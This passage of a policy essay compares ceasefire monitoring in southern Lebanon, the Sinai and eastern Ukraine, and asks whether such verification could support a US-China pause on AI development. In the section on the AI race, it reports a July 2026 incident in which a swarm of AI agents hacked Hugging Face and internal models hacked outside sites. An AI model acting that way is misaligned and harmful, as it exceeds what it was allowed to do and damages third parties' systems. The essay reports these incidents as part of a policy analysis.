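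Lebanese suspicion of the Mechanism also grew. After an Israeli strike killed three Lebanese soldiers on 6 June, a channel linked to Hezbollah claimed that the soldiers had cleared their journey with the Mechanism and that Israel knew their vehicle's number plate, according to Ynet. Israel said it was investigating. The accusation may be false, but a body that passes information about one side's movements to the other depends on people trusting that nobody will misuse it.

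On 26 June Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement that ties Israel's gradual withdrawal to the verified disarmament of Hezbollah. Security Council Report's *Lebanon* (2026) notes that the agreement creates a military coordination group with American participation and gives no role to UNIFIL. Washington chose General Joseph Clearfield, a former head of the Mechanism, to lead the group, according to Annahar's *Lebanon-Israel ceasefire moves forward as Iran and U.S. back rival visions*. Hezbollah's leader called the agreement "null and void".

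The fighting has eased since then but has not stopped. UNIFIL observed 521 air strikes in the four months to 20 October, still 47 times the number in the four months before the war (Libnanews, *Sud-Liban : la FINUL a observé 521 frappes aériennes en quatre mois*, 2026). In November the Lebanese presidency accused Israel of failing to comply with the framework (Ya Libnan, *Lebanon, US discuss post-UNIFIL plans*, 2026). Israel accuses Lebanon of failing to dismantle Hezbollah's sites.

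UNIFIL's mandate ends on 31 December 2026, largely because the United States wanted the mission closed. In November diplomats were still discussing who would monitor southern Lebanon afterwards. *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026) reported in August that Israel and Lebanon had agreed on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as possible verifiers. Switzerland had served as a monitor in Korea, and Indonesia in Vietnam. The United States was also considering a separate force like the one that monitors the peace between Egypt and Israel, according to *US reportedly mulling Egypt-like monitoring team for Lebanon* (Naharnet, 2026). The head of UN peacekeeping warned that the Lebanese and Israeli armies might soon have nobody standing between them (Kossaify, *Lebanese and Israeli forces could be left face-to-face*, 2026).

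### Votes, allies and leverage

A chair who could break ties allowed a commission to reach findings, but the parties usually ignored them. One exception came in 1953, when Israel began digging a canal in the demilitarised zone on the Syrian border. General Vagn Bennike, the Danish officer who led the UN observers, told Israel to stop. Israel refused until the United States publicly suspended economic aid in October, then halted the work within days. Bennike's ruling had given the United States a neutral reason to apply pressure.

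Israel's border with Lebanon was fairly calm from 1949 until the late 1960s. Its commission worked under almost the same text as the Syrian one, so voting rules cannot explain this calm either. Israel and Lebanon had no demilitarised zone to quarrel over, and neither government wanted a fight.

Members whom the parties choose tend to defend their sponsors, as Poland did in Korea and on both Vietnam commissions. But in 1962 Canada voted to endorse a finding against South Vietnam and, by implication, the United States. Canada probably accepted this criticism of its ally to win India's vote against the North. It had a reason to compromise because both sides needed the support of a third member, India. Nobody on Korea's evenly divided commission had that reason.

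A commission can also assign blame when every member has a veto. From 1996 to 2000 the United States, France, Israel, Lebanon and Syria ran a monitoring group that handled complaints about attacks on civilians in the conflict between Israel and Hezbollah. All five had to agree on each statement, yet the group repeatedly named the side that had broken the rules. Its task was narrower than that of the commissions in Vietnam, because it tried to protect civilians rather than stop the war. Syria also had influence over Hezbollah.

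The American chair in Lebanon had more influence over Israel than any UN officer, which may be why Israel suspended the strike at Yanuh. But the United States either could not or would not make Israel leave the five positions. The Lebanese government still accepted the American role despite the alliance with Israel, and in June 2026 it signed an agreement that gave Washington an even larger one, presumably because it saw nobody else who could influence Israel. The analyst Matthew Levitt, in The Washington Institute's *Operationalizing the Trilateral Framework Agreement*, calls the United States "effectively a partner to the agreement" but still wants it to lead the verification. Hezbollah, which has the weapons that the verifiers would have to find, has no reason to trust a body led by the United States.

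No outside state could press the United States or China as Washington pressed Israel in 1953. A deciding vote on violations of an AI pause would therefore probably give the losing government a reason to walk out, as it did in the Mixed Armistice Commissions. The Geneva rule of 1954 is less demanding and might last longer. Members who disagreed would each submit their evidence, and the two governments would decide for themselves how to respond. A majority could still be allowed to order an inspection, as in 1949, because a government can lose that vote without being found guilty of a violation.

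## Why did sensors and patrols help in the Sinai and not in eastern Ukraine?

Egypt and Israel kept a ceasefire in the Sinai desert from January 1974 until they signed a peace treaty in March 1979. A ceasefire in eastern Ukraine was first agreed in 2014, but monitors counted hundreds of breaches a day for much of it, and Russia ended it with a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The monitors in Ukraine had more advanced equipment than those in the Sinai, including drones. The most important difference was probably that Egypt and Israel both stood to gain by complying, while Russia and Ukraine never agreed on what compliance should lead to. With only two cases, though, other explanations fit almost as well.

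### American civilians in the passes

Israel had occupied the Sinai since 1967. In October 1973 the Egyptian army attacked across the Suez Canal, and by the ceasefire each army held ground on the other's side. UN troops moved in between them, but the shooting went on. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) cites the Egyptian general Mohamed el-Gamasy, who counted 452 incidents before mid-January 1974 and wrote that Egypt was deliberately wearing the Israelis down. Then a first disengagement agreement moved the Israeli army about 20 kilometres back from the canal and created a buffer zone, and both sides kept to its terms.

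The next dispute was over two mountain passes, the Giddi and the Mitla, about 30 kilometres from the canal. Tanks need constant resupply by truck, and most trucks crossing the Sinai would have to use the passes. Israel also had an electronic listening station at the western end of the Giddi. In March 1975 its defence minister, Shimon Peres, said Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack and would have only six under the terms then on offer. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, insisted that Israel leave the passes but would not formally renounce the state of war in return, and the talks collapsed.

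The Sinai Interim Agreement of 4 September 1975 got round the problem by putting American civilians in the passes. Israel withdrew east of them and gave up the oil fields on the Gulf of Suez. Egypt let non-military Israeli cargo through the canal. Both governments promised not to use force against each other, and the agreement was to last until a new one replaced it.

About 4,200 UN troops controlled the buffer zone. Each army could keep at most 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 short-range artillery pieces in a limited-force zone on its side of the buffer. UN teams inspected these zones every two weeks, and either government could demand an extra inspection, which had to take place within 24 hours. American aircraft photographed the area every seven to ten days, and Washington filtered the results before passing them to both governments and the UN. Egypt and Israel could also fly their own reconnaissance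 aircraft up to the middle of the buffer zone, on alternate days.

Israel kept its listening station, which now stood inside the buffer zone, and Egypt built one of its own nearby with $13 million from the United States. Each station could have up to 250 staff, armed only with light weapons for self-defence. An American official at the gate logged every arrival and departure. American inspectors could go anywhere in the station to look for forbidden weapons, but they had no authority to find out what the listening equipment could do.

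In the passes, up to 200 American civilians ran three watch stations and four fields of ground sensors. Congress approved this part of the plan reluctantly, a few months after the fall of Saigon, and barred serving soldiers and intelligence officers from operating the system.

A Joint Commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives met in the buffer zone under a UN chairman. It had no voting rule, and the protocol required the parties only to consider problems "in order to reach agreement". The Americans and the UN troops sent their findings directly to both governments without waiting for the commission to agree on the facts, so it could not deadlock in the same way as the Korean commission.

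The American part of the system was working less than six months after the signing. The State Department signed a contract with E-Systems, a Texas electronics company, on 16 January 1976. Work at the site began a week later, crews installed all four sensor fields in four days, and the system was ready on 19 February. According to the mission's own history, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, this was possible because the US military already had suitable sensors in its depots, mostly types it had used in Southeast Asia. Monitors of an AI pause could start this quickly only if someone had already developed and tested their equipment.

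### How an alarm became a finding

The mission had between 200 and 300 sensors. At first it relied mainly on seismic sensors, and it later added other kinds to confirm what the seismic ones detected.

| Sensor | What it registered | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | Vehicles at 500 metres, people at 50 |
| Acoustic | Sound, for 15 seconds after three seismic alarms within 20 seconds | Vehicles at 100 metres, people at 30 |
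| Magnetic | Moving iron or steel | A truck at 15 to 20 metres, a person with a rifle at 3 to 4 |
| Strain cable | The weight of anything crossing a buried cable | Cables up to several hundred metres long |
| Infrared | Movement across a road or path, and its direction | Gaps of 3 to 17 metres |

Technicians set the seismic sensors in rows of three at right angles to the road. A light vehicle triggered only the nearest sensor, while a heavy one also triggered those farther away, so the operators could estimate a vehicle's weight. They could also work out its speed and direction as it moved through the sensor field. Each sensor sent a radio signal to a watch station, where a machine recorded it on a paper strip.

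When an alarm showed them where to look, the two operators on duty tried to identify the intruder through binoculars or a telescope, or at night through a device that amplified starlight. They could make out a large vehicle 20 kilometres away by day and 5 kilometres away at night. If they saw something suspicious and could not identify it, they alerted the nearest UN unit, which sent a patrol to intercept it.

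The system needed this human check because about 6,000 vehicles drove through the sensor fields every month, nearly all of them with permission. Camels, gazelles, helicopters and jogging UN soldiers also set off alarms. Rodents, attracted by salt from the technicians' sweat, chewed through the electrical connectors until the technicians started wearing gloves.

The western end of the Giddi Pass had no watch station. The builders could not find the rocks surveyors had used to mark the planned site of the base camp, so they put the camp somewhere else, out of sight of that entrance. Patrols had to drive out to investigate each alarm until technicians installed a remote-controlled television camera, and Bedouin herders then kept stealing the camera's batteries to run their own televisions.

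When the operators saw a violation, they radioed the base camp, where a State Department officer wrote and signed the report. E-Systems staff ran the equipment but could not issue a finding. The officer sent the same teleprinter message to both governments and to UN headquarters in Jerusalem and Ismailia, and it could arrive within five minutes of the violation. Washington first wanted to send alerts only to the two listening stations, whose staff would translate and relay them. Egypt and Israel both insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries, so neither had to rely on a version that the other side or its own field officers might have altered.

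Vannoni considers the equipment's simplicity an advantage because both armies could understand it and had little reason to suspect that it was secretly collecting other information. The sensors were unclassified and sent unencrypted signals. They also couldn't show whether someone had tampered with them, but this mattered less because operators could often see the road. Sensors in a data centre would need much stronger protection, because nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

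### Ninety violations in four years

The Sinai system covered about 620 square kilometres and ran from 22 February 1976 to 25 January 1980. The sensors registered about 200 activations a day, or roughly 287,000 in all. From these the mission reported 90 violations, about one for every 3,200 activations. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. The rest were 19 flights by unidentified aircraft and two intrusions by unidentified people. All were minor, and the Joint Commission settled them without much difficulty.

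The Americans could detect Israeli violations more easily than Egyptian ones, so the figures do not show that Israel cheated more. The area they watched began at Israel's front line but stopped about eight kilometres short of Egypt's. An Israeli patrol that strayed over the line set off the sensors at once, while an Egyptian patrol could have gone several kilometres into the buffer zone before the Americans noticed. The lines were also poorly marked at first, and operators told Vannoni that both armies sometimes tested the system. An AI pause would produce similarly misleading figures if monitors could see far more of one country's data centres than of the other's.

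The mission helped most clearly by explaining activity that looked like the start of an attack. Soon after it began work, Israeli target practice alarmed the Egyptians, and Egyptian blasting at a construction site alarmed the Israelis. In each case the Americans quickly found out what was happening and told the alarmed side. Later the two armies used the mission to warn each other of artillery practice and other exercises near the buffer zone. Fortna's theory of peacekeeping would predict this kind of help.

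Monitoring the passes cost $92.7 million, including about $21 million for setup. *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the cost at about $103 million, including the mission's later work up to April 1982.

### How much credit do the monitors deserve?

Vannoni calls the confidence from American and UN monitoring "a major contributor" to the peace between Egypt and Israel. The study comes from a centre at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, and the centre exists to promote this kind of monitoring. The study's account of the equipment is detailed and mostly agrees with the mission's history, but it is not a neutral source on how much the equipment achieved.

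Independent assessments are scarce. In 1981 the GAO called the mission "an unqualified success", but it relied mainly on American officials and the mission's own reports. The GAO's more probing *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), as quoted by Vannoni, found that the surveillance was "of secondary importance to the actual American presence". The Defense Department had advised from the outset that the sensors could do their job with far fewer people, but the mission kept its staff because the United States wanted to be seen there.

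Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who had commanded the UN force, wrote that the Americans had added very little security because they watched a tiny part of the desert with old-fashioned equipment. He was defending the reputation of his own troops, and Vannoni replies that small places such as the passes can decide a war. But Siilasvuo accepted that the American presence did a good deal to discourage either side from attacking, which agrees with the GAO's view that people mattered more than sensors.

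The timing also makes it hard to credit the sensors with keeping the peace. The two armies had already kept to the first disengagement agreement for two years, with UN troops and American flights but no ground sensors. Peace also held after the Americans switched the sensors off in 1980. The UN force was replaceable too. When the Soviet Union blocked renewal of the force's mandate in July 1979, the American mission took over the inspections, and a new multinational force replaced the mission in 1982.

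The American presence probably did more to make the agreement possible than to make the armies obey it. Peres had insisted on it, and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who mediated the talks, said there would have been no agreement without it. Kissinger was defending the plan before a sceptical Congress, but he had little reason to invent the demand, since he had not wanted the United States to take on the job. Once Israel had left the passes, Sadat could show Egyptians that negotiation recovered land, which made the next round of talks easier. We don't know how well the system would have warned of an invasion, because neither side attempted one.

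### Three hundred thousand violations in one year

In the spring of 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian-backed separatists seized parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. That March the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent an unarmed civilian Special Monitoring Mission (SMM). All 57 OSCE member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, had to agree to create the mission and to extend it.

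Negotiators in Minsk, Belarus, agreed on a ceasefire in September 2014 and another in February 2015. Both sides were to pull back their heavy weapons, and the OSCE was to monitor the ceasefire and the withdrawal. The second agreement also set out political steps, including local elections, special status for the separatist areas and the return of the border with Russia to Ukrainian control. Within days of the second ceasefire, Russian-backed forces captured the railway town of Debaltseve.

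The mission patrolled by day and relied at night mostly on fixed cameras and on officers at small bases near the front. It flew drones over places patrols could not reach. OSCE's *2019 Trends and observations* reports 299,633 ceasefire violations in 2019, an average of about 820 a day. This was 4% fewer than in 2018 and 25% fewer than in 2017, when the total must have been about 400,000. The fighting killed 19 civilians and injured 129 in 2019.

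These totals are not directly comparable with the 90 violations in the Sinai, because the OSCE could count a single explosion or burst of gunfire as a violation. Still, there was clearly more fighting in Ukraine. Monitors there recorded about as many violations in one year as the Sinai sensors recorded alarms of every kind in four years.

The two sides in eastern Ukraine sometimes fired much less when they chose to. After they recommitted to the ceasefire in March 2019, violations fell by 61% but returned to their old level within four days. After they recommitted again in July, violations fell by 80% and stayed low for 40 days. A stronger agreement took effect on 27 July 2020, and the average fell from 623 violations a day to 33, according to OSCE annual report figures published in the Kyiv Post.

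That improvement did not last either. Ukrinform's *Number of ceasefire breaches in Sep up 30% against Aug* (2021) gives an average of 273 breaches a day for the first half of September 2021, eight times the level just after the agreement.

### Violations without consequence

The OSCE mission had a mandate to establish and report facts, but not to rule on who had broken the ceasefire. For example, the summary of its daily report of 22 December 2021 lists 564 violations in the Donetsk region, including 74 explosions, without saying which side was responsible. It does record that separatist fighters had refused to let a patrol pass near the town of Zolote.

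The monitors could come close to naming a culprit when the evidence was strong. In January 2015 rockets killed about 30 people in the government-held port of Mariupol. After examining the craters, the mission reported that the rockets had come from separatist-held ground near the villages of Oktiabr and Zaichenko. But it had no power to demand punishment, and no commission met to decide how to respond.

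The closest thing to such a commission was a joint centre that the Ukrainian and Russian general staffs set up in September 2014. The parties to the Minsk agreements later gave it the job of helping to remove obstacles to the monitors' work. After the Russian officers left in December 2017, the mission had no body through which to take a complaint to both armies at once.

In March 2015 the leaders of the European Union tied their economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of the Minsk agreements. They did not ease the sanctions after quiet months and usually did not tighten them after violent ones, so the monitoring mission's careful daily counts of violations had little effect on anyone's incentives.

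### Closed roads and jammed drones

In the Sinai, both governments let the Americans move freely around the area they were watching. The monitors in Ukraine were promised safe access to the whole country, but they often could not get through. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments to Fulfilment* (2020) lists 566 restrictions in the second half of 2019, 93% of them outside government-controlled territory. In 402 cases the monitors were refused access altogether.

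Most of these refusals were in the south of the Donetsk region, on roads towards the Russian border. Separatist fighters at one checkpoint, near the village of Verkhnoshyrokivske, turned patrols back 96 times in six months. They usually claimed an operation or mine clearance was under way in the area. If a patrol got through, fighters often stopped it at the next checkpoint. As a result, the mission could see little of the border, where Russian weapons and soldiers could enter, much as inspectors at North Korea's ports of entry could see little of its long border with China.

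Verkhnoshyrokivske, formerly called Oktiabr, is one of the two villages near which the Mariupol rockets were fired. Fighters at the other, Zaichenko, stopped or delayed patrols 68 times in the same six months. The refusals closed the area that the monitors had most reason to inspect, though they may have had nothing to do with the attack nearly five years earlier.

The Ukrainian side obstructed the monitors too, though much less often. Its soldiers refused them entry to heavy-weapons storage areas eight times in those six months. People fired at the mission's drones 43 times, 15 of them in government-controlled areas. In September 2019 a Ukrainian officer warned the mission that any drone flying near the village of Topolyne would be shot down.

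Jamming was a more frequent problem for the drones than gunfire. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021) reports that in two weeks of early 2021 the mission's drones suffered probable jamming 33 times, on both sides of the line, and were shot at four times. The monitors had bought the drones partly to see past the checkpoints, but the armies found ways to interfere with the drones too.

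### The end of the mission, and plans for another

On 21 February 2022 Russia recognised the two separatist areas as independent states, and President Putin said the next day that the Minsk agreements no longer existed. Russia invaded on 24 February. The OSCE evacuated its international monitors, and Russia refused to extend the mission's mandate, which ran out on 31 March.

Attempts to stop the war have revived the question of who would monitor a new ceasefire. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine each accepted an American proposal to stop striking energy infrastructure for 30 days. They did not create a body to monitor compliance, and each soon accused the other of violations. A 28-point American peace plan made public in November 2025 would have put a Peace Council, headed by President Trump, in charge of monitoring the settlement, with sanctions for violations.

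In the Paris Declaration of January 2026, a group of mostly European governments that support Ukraine endorsed a different arrangement. The United States would lead the monitoring of a ceasefire, and a special commission would decide who was responsible for breaches and choose a remedy. This would correct the most obvious weaknesses of the OSCE's mandate and give Washington a role like the one it had in the Sinai. But Russia was not a party to the declaration. The front was also more than 1,000 kilometres long, and Moscow needed American support much less than Egypt and Israel did in 1975.

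### Which differences mattered?

The two ceasefires differed in almost every respect that might affect whether monitoring works.

| | Sinai, 1976–80 | Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Two passes in a nearly empty desert | A line of about 420 kilometres through towns and farmland |
| Parties | Two governments that commanded their own armies | Ukraine, the separatists, and Russia, which signed but denied being a party to the conflict |
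| Outside power | The United States, which both sides trusted and wanted aid from | None that both sides trusted |
| Limits | Fixed lines and numbers, with inspections every two weeks | Fixed withdrawal distances, with frequent obstruction of inspections |
| Findings | The same report to both sides, usually naming the violator | Public reports that seldom said who had fired |
| Next step | Talks that returned more land to Egypt | Political steps whose order the parties disputed |

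Terrain made monitoring easier in the Sinai, but it cannot explain why the armies there stopped shooting, because the 452 incidents of 1973–74 happened in the same region with UN troops already present. Terrain did not make calm impossible in eastern Ukraine either. The daily count of ceasefire violations there fell by about 95% in the summer of 2020, along the same line and with the same mission watching, and better equipment cannot explain that drop.

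Clear limits alone did not prevent violations. The Minsk agreements specified how far back each kind of heavy weapon had to be moved, yet in 2019 the OSCE still found more than 3,600 weapons where they were not allowed, about three quarters of them in separatist areas. In the Sinai, clearer lines coincided with the end of the shooting in January 1974. But Egypt also obtained an Israeli withdrawal that month and had less reason to keep up the pressure, so the effect of the lines cannot be separated from that of the deal.

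Letting monitors assign blame would probably not have saved the ceasefire in Ukraine. The findings against Israel over Qibya and against both sides in Vietnam stopped neither conflict. Assigning blame worked better in the Sinai because the government at fault usually wanted to correct the violation. The Americans found forbidden weapons on their first inspection of the Israeli listening station, and the Israelis had removed them by the time the inspectors returned three days later.

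We cannot tell from these cases whether American leverage or the prospect of a settlement mattered more, because both were present in the Sinai and absent in Ukraine. The two factors also depended on each other. Washington could influence Sadat largely because he hoped it would help him recover the rest of the Sinai. In Ukraine, Kyiv wanted security and control of its border before it gave the separatist areas a political role, while Moscow wanted elections and special status first. France and Germany mediated for years but could not get the two governments to agree on the order of these steps. An American mediator with more to offer might have done better, or might have met the same refusal.

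The most convincing explanation is that both sides in the Sinai wanted to comply. This argument is circular if the only evidence that they wanted to comply is that they did, but the Sinai offers some evidence from before the agreement. Late in 1973 Israel had to keep about 100,000 troops west of the Suez Canal, and its economy was running at 70% of capacity because so many reservists were in uniform. Egypt's president, Sadat, had fallen out with the Soviet Union, his main supplier of weapons, and he reopened the canal in June 1975, before he had a deal. Both sides therefore had reasons, unrelated to the quality of monitoring, to want an agreement.

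In Ukraine the warning signs also came early. Russian officers left the joint centre more than four years before the invasion, and separatist fighters were closing the roads to the border well before violations rose again in 2021. Those acts showed that one side no longer wanted the monitors to do their job, even during the quiet months of 2020. They did not prove that Moscow was planning a larger war, since it may only have been hiding its supplies to the separatists. In an AI pause, repeated refusals to let inspectors into the same few data centres would be a better guide to a government's intentions than a low count of violations.

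## Do the United States and China have the reasons that make enemies stop?

Egypt and Israel stopped shooting in January 1974 largely because the fighting was hurting both and an American mediator offered a deal. The political scientist William Zartman called such a conflict "ripe" and argued that negotiations seldom succeed otherwise. By his test, the United States and China were not ready for an AI pause in late 2026. Both governments said humans should stay in control of AI, but neither had publicly offered to stop training more capable models.

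### When is a conflict ripe?

Zartman set out the idea in *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and refined it over the next two decades. A conflict is ripe when both sides are in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and see a way out. In the stalemate, neither side can win by fighting harder, and both are suffering more than they are willing to bear. To see a way out, leaders must think that a settlement is possible and that the enemy wants one too.

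Ripeness depends on what leaders believe, so a government that is losing badly but expects new weapons next year may see no stalemate. Zartman also thought an approaching catastrophe, or one the parties had narrowly escaped, could push them to act by showing how much worse things might get. But ripeness only makes a settlement possible, and leaders can fail to act on it.

Critics object that ripeness is easiest to see afterwards, because people judge it by whether the talks succeeded. In Korea the front line hardly moved after the summer of 1951 and both armies were taking heavy losses, which looks like a hurting stalemate. Yet the armistice came two years later, a few months after Stalin died and his successors decided to end the war. One can say the conflict became ripe only in 1953, but the theory would not have helped anyone predict that date.

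Zartman argued that observers can look in advance for signs that enemies are ready to negotiate, such as mounting costs or leaders admitting that they cannot win. Anyone who applies his theory to AI should therefore say beforehand which signs would count. The clearest would be a public offer by either president to pause AI development if the other did. A weaker sign would be either government holding back its own leading AI companies.

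### A race without a stalemate

The history of armistices gives opponents of a pause a strong argument. Enemies stop when they are exhausted and no longer expect to win. The country leading in AI expects to win and the race is not yet hurting it, so it has no reason to stop. The country behind cannot create a pause alone.

Exhaustion came before the ceasefires in Korea and the Sinai, but rivals have also stopped without it. The United States and the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in 1958, when they were not at war. The United States was ahead, and Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a halt would help it stay ahead. The country that is ahead can therefore have a reason to stop, but the same reason may lead the other side to refuse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could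 keep it from catching up.

American officials talk as if they expect to win. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and the lead American official in the AI talks, said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. He thought China was probably many years behind in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators had claimed in the summer that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides in a stalemate doubt that they can win, but neither the United States nor China sounds doubtful in public.

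Private views may differ. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model, came to the best American models.

The AI race has done the United States and China little harm so far. It brings both countries investment and useful products, while the worst harms are still forecasts. The most alarming incident came in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. The two companies paused training on new models but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

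The same two governments behave differently when both are being hurt. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Each side could hurt the other and neither could win quickly, which probably helps explain why they agreed on a trade truce. They have since extended it to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nothing in AI yet hurts both governments in this way.

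### Fear in place of exhaustion

Supporters of a pause reply that winning is worth nothing if the winner loses control of what it has built. The state that is ahead may also doubt that its lead will last. A simple calculation shows that either belief could give a state a reason to stop, as a stalemate does in war.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, a pause that both sides keep at 40, and a loss of control at −1,000. These numbers are invented. Let r be the risk that somebody loses control, and p the government's chance of winning if nobody does. Racing is then worth:

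(1 − r) × 100p − 1,000r

With an 80% chance of winning and no risk of losing control, racing is worth 80, twice as much as the pause. Racing becomes worse than pausing once the risk of losing control passes about 4%. If the government thinks its chance of winning is only 50%, a 1% risk is enough to make pausing better. So a country that is ahead and unhurt can still be better off stopping.

The calculation assumes that both sides keep the pause and that stopping removes the danger instead of postponing it. A government that expected its rival to cheat would value a pause at much less than 40. A government that was behind might do the same if the pause froze the gap. Both leaders also have to believe in the risk, and they can dismiss a forecast more easily than a list of people already killed or wounded.

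The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggests why Beijing might fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party's first concern is to stay in power, and an AI system that caused widespread chaos in China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can manage its own companies, so it may worry most about an American lab that rushes out a new model under pressure from investors. This is the think tank's inference, not a stated Chinese position. It also cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who warns that people in China use "loss of control" in many different senses, so the American and Chinese presidents could both endorse the phrase while fearing different things.

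Fear of a shared disaster has helped rivals reach limited agreements before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and they signed the test ban treaty less than ten months later. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to check. A frightening AI accident might likewise produce a quick agreement on whatever was easiest to check, even if it left out the most dangerous work.

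### Talks in 2026, but no pause

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open an official dialogue on AI, the first between their governments in two years. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In Zartman's terms, he was denying that a way out existed. No public evidence shows that Washington had asked Beijing whether it would pause. Beijing did not make it easier to ask, because, as Xiao complains, it had never publicly said what it wanted from the dialogue.

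China's state broadcaster, CCTV, came closest to setting out Chinese terms in a post shortly before the September talks. It called on the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and on the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies, singling out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second demand. The Trump administration had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, while leaving openly available Chinese models alone. This is the weaker of the two signs of ripeness, but the controls restricted who could use finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

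Before hosting Xi in Washington in late September, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). That claim was doubtful, because Xi used the summit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

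The channel is meant to let each side warn the other quickly about a serious incident. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier direct lines between the two capitals have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A working channel would let the two governments talk during an AI crisis, as the joint commission in Korea let the two sides talk during crises there, but it would have no freeze to supervise.

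It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the presidents would advance the dialogue at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). There seems to be no public report of a separate session.

The two governments also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. The account from Xinhua, China's state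 news agency, mentions neither the guardrails nor the agreement on human decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In it, Xi asks for closer coordination on AI security risks, and Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

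Chinese scholars who favour cooperation have not proposed a pause either. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors, but he lists verification and distrust among the obstacles to cooperation on military AI (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). He told the Straits Times that an incident channel only requires both sides to admit they are vulnerable. His colleague Xiao would start with emergency contact points and joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Xiao also advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

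Some American company leaders want more restraint than their government does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in a September essay, though he also wrote there that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training runs and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. The Next Web reported on 30 November that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

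David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the regulation would serve the companies it covers. Leading companies can gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models, so self-interest is at best a partial explanation. Neither company's proposal would bind China, and both would let AI capabilities keep growing.

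### Is an armistice the right comparison?

The analyst Sean Durns rejects an AI pause with China in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*. He argues that Beijing lies about important matters, that the Soviet Union broke many of its arms agreements, and that American intelligence, which has lost many of its sources in China, would probably miss violations. He adds that elected leaders who championed an agreement are reluctant to admit it is failing. Since the United States cannot match China in scale, he wants it to rely on better technology.

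Distrust alone is a weak objection to a pause, because armistices exist for enemies who distrust each other. The Soviet record is a reason to refuse an unverified pause, which is a narrower conclusion than Durns draws from it. One of the worst Soviet violations, a huge secret biological weapons programme, took place under a convention that provided for no inspections. Durns's doubt about detection is more serious, and it would be decisive if inspectors could not make up for weak intelligence. He does not consider whether the United States could lose control of the technology he wants it to win with.

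The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, wants a halt but thinks the usual precedents, such as nuclear non-proliferation, are misleading. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) proposes a defensive coalition, in which rivals unite against a greater threat, as a better comparison. Its examples include Athens and Sparta against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. None of these rivals had to exhaust each other first, so the comparison is a direct reply to the argument based on the lack of a stalemate between the United States and China.

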